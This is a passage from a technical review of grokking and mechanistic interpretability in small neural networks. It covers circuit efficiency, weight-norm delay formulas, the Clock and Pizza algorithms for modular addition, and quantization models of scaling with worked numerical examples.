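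It is less clear whether there is a threshold norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks whose weight norm was held fixed throughout training generalised at every norm tested, although the time they took grew exponentially with the norm.

### Circuit efficiency, and losing a rule again

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) try to explain why the solution that follows the rule should have smaller weights than the one that memorises. They suppose that a network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorises and one that generalises, and that both can get every training example right. They call a circuit efficient if it gives the right answer a high score using small weights.

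The network learns the memorising circuit first because that circuit is quicker to learn. Training rewards higher scores for the right answers, while weight decay penalises large weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces the same scores with smaller weights, strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit can lower the total penalty. Held-out accuracy rises once the generalising circuit dominates. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two lookup tables of adjustable strength. They saw delayed generalisation only if the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, held-out loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast, there was no delay.

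Memorising should become less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example is one more thing to memorise. A circuit that follows the rule already handles new examples, so its efficiency should not change. Varma and colleagues tested this with networks trained on random answers, which the networks could only memorise. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned addition did not. There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorising is more efficient than following the rule.

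The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if training continues on a set smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113 until they were perfect, then continued on only part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The change from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy was sharp and came at the same training-set size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The networks lost the rule even though they already answered every remaining training example correctly and received no new or conflicting ones.

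The two circuits might also settle into a balance close to the critical size. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of that size, and at least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy, such as 83 percent. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allows such a balance but doesn't require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

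The two accounts are largely compatible. Liu and colleagues also found that the band of good norms narrows with less data, so ungrokking does not refute their account. But circuit efficiency explains why the amount of data matters, and it predicted ungrokking before anyone had observed it.

### Delays without weight decay

Both accounts rely mostly on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their most dramatic run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits.

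In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) show that a network can generalise while still memorising. They replaced 35 percent of the training answers for modular addition with random ones and used no weight decay. The network memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly every held-out sum right. It used different neurons for memorising and for following the rule. Removing the neurons whose weights lacked a periodic pattern lowered accuracy on the wrong answers but left held-out accuracy high. With weight decay, the memorising neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the true sums even for examples whose training answers were wrong. Very strong weight decay made some networks lose the rule after learning it, because their weights shrank almost to zero. Unlike ungrokking, this failure does not require any change in the data.

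Vedantam and colleagues found a delay in an even simpler case, a linear classifier without hidden layers or weight decay. The classifier draws a boundary between two classes, and its offset determines the boundary's distance from the origin. If the training points nearest the boundary come mostly from one class, they gradually push the offset the wrong way. Held-out accuracy recovers only when the other weights have grown so large that the offset hardly matters. The norm therefore rises as the model generalises, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues describe.

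Delayed generalisation therefore has more than one cause. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews another explanation, in which the network first fits the data using its initial features and only later learns better ones. This explanation also works without weight decay. The paper concludes that nobody has yet unified these explanations.

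### A formula for the delay

Truong and colleagues turn the weight-norm account into a formula. Let *V* be the square of the weight norm. Up to a constant factor, the delay is

*T*_grok − *T*_mem ≈ (1/*γ*) × ln(*V*_mem / *V*_post),

where *V*_mem is the value when the network has memorised the training set, *V*_post is the value after it has generalised, and *γ* is the rate at which *V* shrinks. They argue that *γ* is at least the learning rate times the weight decay. The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly in its parameters once it fits the data.

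Truong and colleagues tested the formula in 293 runs, mostly with one-layer transformers trained on half of an operation table. In ten runs of addition modulo 97, the formula predicted an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the measured average was 1,000. Across seven moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The fitted *γ* was 0.0014, higher than the product of learning rate and weight decay, which was 0.001. They attribute the excess to their optimiser. But shrinking every weight by 0.1 percent shrinks the *squared* norm by about 0.2 percent, so the fitted rate is slower than weight decay alone would produce.

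All 40 runs with weight decay between 0.1 and 1 grokked. Only 3 of 10 did at a weight decay of 2, and none did at 5. None grokked at 0.01 or below, but Truong and colleagues stopped those runs at 15,000 steps, and their formula implies a delay of more than 100,000 steps at 0.01.

All 20 runs on modular multiplication also grokked. At modulus 97, the average delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times the roughly 960 steps for addition. The larger norm ratio for multiplication explains only a small part of this difference, although Truong and colleagues say that it directly predicts the longer delay. *V* fell from 9,622 to 394 for multiplication and from 4,297 to 307 for addition. The logarithms of these ratios are 3.2 and 2.6, which would make the delay only about 1.2 times as long. *V* also shrank slightly faster for multiplication, which should have shortened the delay. It is also unclear why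 multiplication should take larger weights. Apart from the entries for zero, its table is an addition table with the symbols renamed, so the richer structure that Truong and colleagues cite does not seem to explain them.

On sparse parity with three relevant bits, all 15 runs generalised when they fitted the training data or slightly before. The norm was larger at the end than when the network first fitted the data. This agrees with the theory, which allows a delay only if the norm falls. But the networks in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* grokked with their norm held constant, so a falling norm is not necessary in general. The formula is useful as a rough forecast for one type of network and task. In 60 runs of addition, its average error was about 35 percent, and it nearly always overestimated.

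### Shortening the delay

If large values help a network to memorise, limiting them might speed up generalisation. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, rescaled each token's vector to length 1 throughout the network and limited the size of the output scores. On addition modulo 113, this cut the average time to generalise from 54,160 epochs to about 2,400, and training and held-out accuracy rose together. When the learning rate was six times higher, the standard network took 7,800 epochs and the modified one took 820. The size of the improvement therefore depends a lot on how well the standard network is tuned.

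Yildirim also removed the delay by making attention give equal weight to all three input tokens. This suits addition, where the order of the two numbers does not matter.

Rescaling the vectors had the opposite effect on the permutation table, where order matters, unlike in addition. Standard networks generalised in 8 of 10 runs. The rescaled networks did not generalise in any of their 10, even after 100,000 epochs, though they fitted the training set perfectly. Fixing the length of the vectors evidently does not stop a network from memorising, so it probably helps with addition for some other reason, such as suiting the circular pattern networks use to represent the numbers.

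Hampton and colleagues examined a version of this design in 960 runs. In one experiment, they tested all 16 on/off combinations of four changes: rescaling the vectors, normalising the output weights, multiplying the output scores by 10, and weight decay. The table shows the average number of epochs needed to exceed 95 percent held-out accuracy with weight decay on.

| Output weights normalised | Scores multiplied by 10 | Vectors not rescaled | Vectors rescaled |
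|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| No | Yes | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | No | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | Yes | 9,420 | 820 |

Each of the other entries is the average of 10 successful runs. Rescaling made the networks 8 to 37 times faster, but its effect depended on the other changes. Multiplying the scores by 10 more than halved the time in the unscaled networks with normalised output weights, but gave no benefit when the vectors were also rescaled. Without either weight decay or normalised output weights, no network with rescaled vectors succeeded within 50,000 epochs. Researchers who test such changes one at a time could easily conclude that a helpful change is useless, or the reverse. On other tasks, the complete design succeeded in all 10 runs of multiplication modulo 113 but only 1 of 10 runs of subtraction.

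The data can also shorten the delay, depending on how well the notation suits the rule. In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's 3*n* + 1 experiments, all the networks in bases 6 and 8 fitted their training sets within 1,500 steps, so the delay varied almost entirely because they generalised at different times. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez changed the rule to 5*n* + 1, the bases that needed the fewest distinct numbers were those divisible by 5 instead of 3, and base 6 became about as hard as base 8.

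Gomezjurado Gonzalez relates these thresholds to Varma and colleagues' critical size, but the two measure different things. The threshold for a base is the number of examples a network needs to reach 90 percent within 30,000 steps, while the critical size concerns which solution the network would end up with if training continued indefinitely. A network that doesn't reach 90 percent within 30,000 steps may need more training rather than more examples.

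### Sparse parity and a different kind of plateau

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity with new random strings at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. Accuracy on both training and held-out strings stayed near 50 percent for most of training, then rose quickly.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the network finds the right bits by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Networks with the same initial weights took a similar time to learn even when they received different strings, so the outcome did not depend mainly on luck during training. Making the network wider also helped less than it would if each extra neuron were another independent guess.

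From the start of training, the gradient contains a weak signal about which bits matter. Suppose each string has five bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. Take a single neuron with equal weights, which is active when most of the bits are +1. In the simplest version of Barak and colleagues' analysis, training changes the weight on each bit in proportion to the average of the answer times that bit, with strings that don't activate the neuron counted as zero. For the first bit, the answer times the bit is the second bit, which tends to be +1 when most bits are. For the third bit, it is the product of the first three bits, which is slightly more likely to be −1 when most bits are +1. The averages are 0.1875 for the first bit and −0.0625 for the third. The weights on the two relevant bits therefore grow while the others shrink a little, even though the neuron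 cannot yet solve the task. With longer strings and more relevant bits, this difference becomes much smaller and learning takes longer.

Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This quantity, an example of a progress measure, grew gradually while accuracy was flat and behaved differently in networks trained on noise.

Sparse parity can also produce grokking. When Barak and colleagues trained networks with weight decay on a small, fixed set of strings, the networks fitted those strings first and generalised much later. Truong and colleagues' 15 runs and the sparse parity experiments in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) showed no delay, but Barak and colleagues' result shows that this is not a general property of the task.

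The two plateaus require different measurements. During grokking, the gap between the training and held-out curves gives the length of the delay, and the weight norm or the strength of each circuit can help explain it. For sparse parity with fresh strings, the gap is zero even if the network stays at chance for 100,000 steps, so a zero gap does not mean that the network learned quickly. It is more useful to measure how long the network takes to rise above chance, how that time grows with the number of bits, and whether the weights on the relevant bits are diverging from the rest. Experimenters can check the weights this way only because the generator specifies which bits are relevant.

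### Sudden accuracy and gradual learning

Even when the answer is a single token, accuracy can jump while learning is gradual, because the network outputs whichever option has the highest score. Suppose the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer to a held-out sum a score of 10, while the generalising circuit gives the right answer a score that starts at 0 and rises by 1 every 1,000 steps. The network will be wrong until step 10,000 and right afterwards. If most held-out sums are similar, accuracy will jump at about that point, even though the generalising circuit has grown at a constant rate.

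Measurements of real networks fit this picture. In Truong and colleagues' runs, the squared norm followed a smooth exponential curve between memorising and generalising. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism for modular addition developed gradually before held-out accuracy rose. An accuracy curve alone therefore shows when behaviour changed, but cannot establish that the network learned the rule at that moment or that it was learning nothing beforehand.

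Some internal quantities change abruptly. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* describes a 2025 comparison of two of them, neural collapse and relative flatness. Neural collapse, in which the network's internal vectors for examples with the same answer bunch together, could happen while the network was still only memorising. Relative flatness, which measures how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly, shifted sharply just as generalisation began. Researchers who describe learning as sudden therefore have to specify which quantity changed suddenly.

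## Finding out which algorithm the network has learned

Two networks can complete the same addition table perfectly using different algorithms, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which algorithm a network has learned. They have to examine its weights and the intermediate values it computes. Nanda and colleagues did this for their one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, and most later studies of such networks start from their account.

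### Addition as rotation

Place the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 evenly around a circle, so that *a* sits at the angle 2π*a*/*p*. Adding two numbers modulo *p* is then the same as adding their angles, because a full turn subtracts *p*. A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, but it can work with their cosines and sines:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

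In Nanda and colleagues' network, the vector for each number *a* contains the cosine and sine of 2π*ka*/*p* for a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. Attention and the MLP together approximate the multiplications in the two identities. The final matrices then give each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly a weighted sum, over the frequencies, of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

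Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 6. At frequency 1, the angles are 154.3° and 308.6°, with cosines −0.901 and 0.623 and sines 0.434 and −0.782. The first identity gives −0.562 + 0.339 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.271 + 0.704 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the position of 2 on the circle, and 3 + 6 is indeed 2 modulo 7. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Frequency | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 6 |
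|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours, compared with 3.5 higher when all three frequencies are combined. With 113 numbers, the difference from a single frequency would be about 0.0015. Combining several frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

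### Evidence from the weights and from interventions

A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over the list. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the vectors for the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 hidden units each closely followed a single frequency. The matrix from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

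Periodic weights suggest that the network works with circles, but they don't show what it does with them. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, activity along the ten directions should follow the cosine and sine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/*p*. These functions explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in that activity, and the formula for the scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the scores.

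They also removed individual frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. Replacing the scores with the formula reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5 percent of variance that the formula missed was making the network slightly worse. When they kept only the MLP activity *outside* the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly, so the network depends almost entirely on these directions.

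### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could use two measures to track how much of it was present at each point in training. Restricted loss is computed after removing everything from the network's scores except a constant and the terms for *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the scores. It measures how well the network would do by memorising, since a memorised table is spread over many frequencies and removing five hardly affects it.

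The two measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation** (up to epoch 1,400). Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Excluded loss rises although training loss stays flat, so the correct training answers depend more and more on the rule. Restricted loss starts to fall. Held-out loss barely changes.
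- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The weights shrink sharply as weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, and held-out loss suddenly drops.

Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they depend on the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when held-out accuracy will jump.

The boundaries between phases are also less sharp than the epoch numbers make them look. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found the same three phases in a network trained on permutations, but they partly overlapped. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) divides training differently. In their account, a network generalises once its predictions respect symmetries such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and the tidy circles usually become visible only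 later.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A different algorithm could pass many of the same tests. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives every position the same weight. Both reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues use the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, and argue that the network with constant attention uses a different one, which they call the "Pizza".

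The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. With *p* = 7, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is at an angle of 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 51.4°, and doubling that also gives 102.9°. All pairs with the same sum modulo *p* have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can approximately double the angle using absolute values, which are easy to build from units that set negative values to zero. The Clock algorithm has to multiply the cosines and sines of its two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues attribute this multiplication to attention.

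The Clock and Pizza algorithms produce different scores. The Pizza algorithm multiplies each frequency's contribution by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This factor is 1 for 1 + 1, but only 0.22 for 3 + 6 at frequency 1, because the two numbers are almost opposite each other. So a Pizza network should have the lowest confidence on nearly opposite pairs, while a Clock network's confidence should not depend on *a* − *b*.

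Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the number vectors to one circle at a time. In the constant-attention network, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. One circle gave 32.8 percent accuracy overall and three gave 91.4 percent, so the network relies on several circles, with some handling the values of *a* − *b* that others miss. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores from each isolated circle, but the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless the researcher also tests a rival.

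They also developed two measures for classifying networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the vectors for *a* and *b*. It should be close to 1 for a Pizza, which depends only on the sum of the two vectors. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the right answer depends mainly on *a* − *b*. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while the ordinary one scored 0.33 and 0.85. Zhong and colleagues also mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention grew, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch.

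Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test of whether their number vectors formed a circle. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these largely unexplained.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. They trained 703 networks of each type and examined groups of hidden units that share a frequency. In both types, the inputs to these units formed the same filled disc of midpoints that defines the Pizza. The disc appeared even in the original Clock network, which they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. Neither of the two measures used to sort networks always separated the types.

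They conclude that both types use the same algorithm, but their results still show a difference. They rate the difference between the two types' distributions of gradient symmetricity as "very strong". Some hidden units in the ordinary networks also contain a term that depends directly on *a* + *b*, as the Clock requires. The ordinary networks therefore seem to be mostly Pizza with some Clock added, a measurable difference but a smaller one than Zhong and colleagues described.

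### Whether networks share one algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues used groups to test universality, the idea that networks trained on the same task always learn the same algorithm. If this were true, researchers would need to analyze only one network for each task. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the numbers under modular addition or the 120 permutations of five objects. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices.

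In their proposed algorithm, the network converts *a* and *b* to matrices, multiplies them and scores each answer *c* by how close it comes to undoing the result. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to Nanda and colleagues' formula. Permutations can be converted to matrices in several ways, called representations. The simplest, called sign, assigns +1 to permutations produced by an even number of swaps and −1 to those produced by an odd number. Another, called standard, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

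In their main network, these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part cut the loss by 70 percent. Across 50 seeds, however, networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues also examined seven groups with two architectures. They conclude that the networks all use the same general algorithm (weak universality) but do not all share the same components (strong universality).

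The frequencies a network learns for modular addition vary similarly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each hidden unit. Which one dominates depends on each frequency's initial strength and how well its phases line up, so finding frequencies 14 and 35 in one network is no reason to expect them in another.

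Researchers disagree even about the general algorithm for permutations. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks trained on permutations of five and six objects and found that they use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group, such as all the permutations that move the first object to third place. Chughtai and colleagues had supported a different, earlier account with fitted formulas and ablations. But such tests mainly show which part of the network's activity matters, and two algorithms can use the same part for different calculations.

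McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, try to unite these accounts. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the cosets have one number in common.

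A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar with approximate cosets. In the table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both. McCracken and colleagues prove that with random frequencies, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest.

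McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers. In MLPs, they could usually replace every hidden unit with a sum of simple waves in *a* and *b* without losing accuracy. In transformers, layers after the first also needed waves in *a* + *b*. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted, except in one-layer networks that receive the numbers without trainable vectors. These networks learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and the researchers do not know why.

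They compare their proposal to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer implements it with a queue or a linked list. At that level of description, the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits may all count as one algorithm. This general description is better for predicting how many frequencies a new network will learn, but researchers need the more detailed one to predict errors, such as a Pizza network's difficulty with nearly opposite numbers.

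The same trigonometry appears in a different kind of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. It received pictures of two letters standing for numbers modulo 23 and had to draw the letter for their sum. Its attention layer contained separate waves for each number, and the next stage contained the products of these waves that the trigonometric addition identities require.

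### Modular multiplication in the wrong basis

Modular multiplication shows how an analysis can miss an algorithm. Doshi and others (2024) and Furuta and others (2024) found that networks use all frequencies for this task, not just a few, which made the solution look more complicated than the one for addition. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that it looked complicated only because the earlier researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

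For a prime modulus, every non-zero number is a power of a single, suitably chosen base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, so the logarithm of 3 is 1 and that of 6 is 3. To multiply 3 by 6, one adds their logarithms to get 4 and looks up 3⁴, which is 4. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 18 is 4 modulo 7.

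A smooth wave in the logarithm looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. For example, one such wave has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 for the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. When the numbers are ordered from 1 to 6, the values become 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. An ordinary Fourier transform of the reordered values shows several frequencies instead of one.

Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, excluding zero but otherwise using Nanda and colleagues' settings. The table compares the two orderings. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if very few hold nearly all the strength.

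| Measure | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the number vectors | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen found the same kind of sparse pattern for ten primes and in about 80 percent of seeds for the prime 113. Nguyen derived the ordering from the structure of multiplication rather than trying many until one looked tidy, which makes the result more convincing. The result also means that a failure to find structure is as much evidence about the method of analysis as about the network.

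The evidence is still mostly about structure, because Nguyen did not remove frequencies to see what happened. Removing frequency 47 would be a precise test of the algorithm. The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. The logarithms of *c* and 113 − *c* differ by 56, so every key frequency except 47 takes the same value for both. Without 47, the network should be unable to distinguish each answer from its negative, and its accuracy should fall to about half.

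### From a proposed algorithm to a tested one

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) give an example of a full test in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. They worked with the 120 permutations of five objects, so each coordinate of the network's vectors is a list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. They calculated from the multiplication table alone that a network should need one of exactly two 16-dimensional subspaces of these lists. Because they made this prediction before training, they could not adjust it to fit the network.

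Jeong and colleagues also predicted how often the networks would be wrong. If the vectors only show whether a permutation is even or odd, each permutation looks the same as 59 others, and no network can be right more than about 1 time in 60. When they removed every useful subspace except the one for even and odd, all ten networks got exactly 149 of 8,640 held-out pairs right, as they had calculated for that split. Across 163 such restrictions, accuracy was on average within 3 percent of the predicted maximum. They acknowledge that this mainly confirms their counting argument, since any network missing the same information would face the same limit.

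Giving networks the right subspace is a stronger test of whether they can use it. Confining the vectors to it reduced the median time to generalise from 64,050 steps to 150, over 20 seeds. Having fewer dimensions to search does not by itself explain this, because networks confined to random subspaces of the same size never even fitted the training set. Starting the vectors closer to the right subspace, without confining them to it, also sped up learning, but starting them closer to a random one did not.

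An intervention like this shows what a network can use, but not what it learns without one. Jeong and colleagues therefore examined the 20 networks they had not modified. At the end of training, a median of 90.5 percent of the squared size of the vectors was in the right subspace, compared with 13.3 percent expected by chance. All 20 networks had learned the same one of the two candidates. In eight of them, however, the share was only 33 to 58 percent, and these networks also generalised perfectly. The researchers could easily have missed this variation if they had examined only one network.

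*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several common interpretability methods, including some causal ones, produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one guards against such false findings, but networks that learned the Clock and Pizza algorithms would both pass that test, so researchers also need to compare the proposed algorithm with a specific alternative.

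The most demanding test of an interpretation is to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the proposed algorithm to build an idealised version of a trained network. It then calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised version, and how much the real network's scores could differ from it. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The paper's own account of how networks combine permutations gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks, while the coset account was hard to turn into a proof. Running a small network on every input would also prove its accuracy, but it wouldn't explain how the network works. If an interpretation guarantees the same result with far fewer checks, it must describe something real about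 the weights.

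## Mixing common and rare tasks: what is learned, what is overwritten and why size matters

A language model's training data contain many tasks, some thousands of times more common than others. Experimenters can build a similar mixture from procedural tasks and set how often each one appears. Researchers have used such mixtures to study why a network's average loss can fall smoothly even though the network learns individual tasks suddenly, and why small networks fail to learn some rare tasks that larger ones learn.

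### Many sudden skills, one smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls predictably with size, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters divides the reducible part of the loss by about the same factor. Particular abilities, however, sometimes appear abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to reconcile these observations. They assume that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, that each skill is either learned or not, and that the most useful skills are learned first. They also assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, with the share of examples that need the *k*-th most common skill proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1).

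A network that has learned the *n* most common skills still has a high loss on examples that need any of the others. The share of those examples is roughly proportional to *n*^−*α*. With *α* = 0.4, learning ten times as many skills divides the remaining loss by about 2.5. Each new skill lowers the loss in a small step, and with enough skills the steps look like a smooth curve. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the loss also follows a power law in the size of the network.

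Michaud and colleagues tested this with a mixture of 500 sparse parity problems. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which three task bits the network has to use. With *α* = 0.4, the most common problem makes up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about 1 in 17,000. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. On each problem, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, as it does when a network learns sparse parity alone. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks learned more of the problems, roughly in order of frequency.

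The details fit less well. The model predicts that a problem half as common takes twice as long to learn, so the rarest problem should take about 6,000 times as long as the most common one, but the measured relationship implies a factor of only about 1,150. The loss also fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. Even if rare problems are learned as quickly as the measurements imply, that alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The limit of 500 problems probably explains some of the rest, because the loss drops towards zero when few problems remain unlearned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the exponents also depend on the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. With the best settings, the exponents mostly fell between the predictions of the quantization model and those of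 a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another.

It is less clear that language models work this way. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and found that the loss on most tokens fell over several increases in size rather than at one. The quantization model is consistent with this result if predicting a token usually takes several skills, but it is then hard to distinguish from a model in which learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

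### Which features a small network keeps

The quantization model assumes that small networks run out of room, but it does not explain how training fills the room they have. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study this directly. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

*L* = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

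With unlimited data, the last term disappears but *A*/*N*^*α* remains. A small model therefore has a minimum loss, which a large enough model can beat with finite data. Researchers fit this formula to finite training runs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold with unlimited data. They use the formula as a reason to look for tasks that only larger models learn.

Their artificial mixture contains 32 regression tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and each task has its own block of positions in the list. The network has to output the numbers in that block, each multiplied by a fixed weight. It first compresses the whole input to *N* numbers, where *N* is the network's width, and then applies a separate linear readout for each task. The network always receives the task's identity, so it only has to learn what to keep when it compresses the input.

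Each number that a task requires is a feature, and its strength is the square of its weight. Discarding a feature raises the network's average squared error on that task by the feature's strength. The effect on the average loss over the whole mixture also depends on how often the task appears, so Huang and colleagues define a feature's utility as its strength times the frequency of its task. They prove that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, since replacing any of them with another would raise the average loss.

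Suppose there are only two tasks, with frequencies 0.95 and 0.05, and that the *j*-th feature of each has strength 1/*j*². The network gains features in this order:

| Width | Feature added | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, feature 1 | 0.050 |
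| 6 | Common task, feature 5 | 0.038 |

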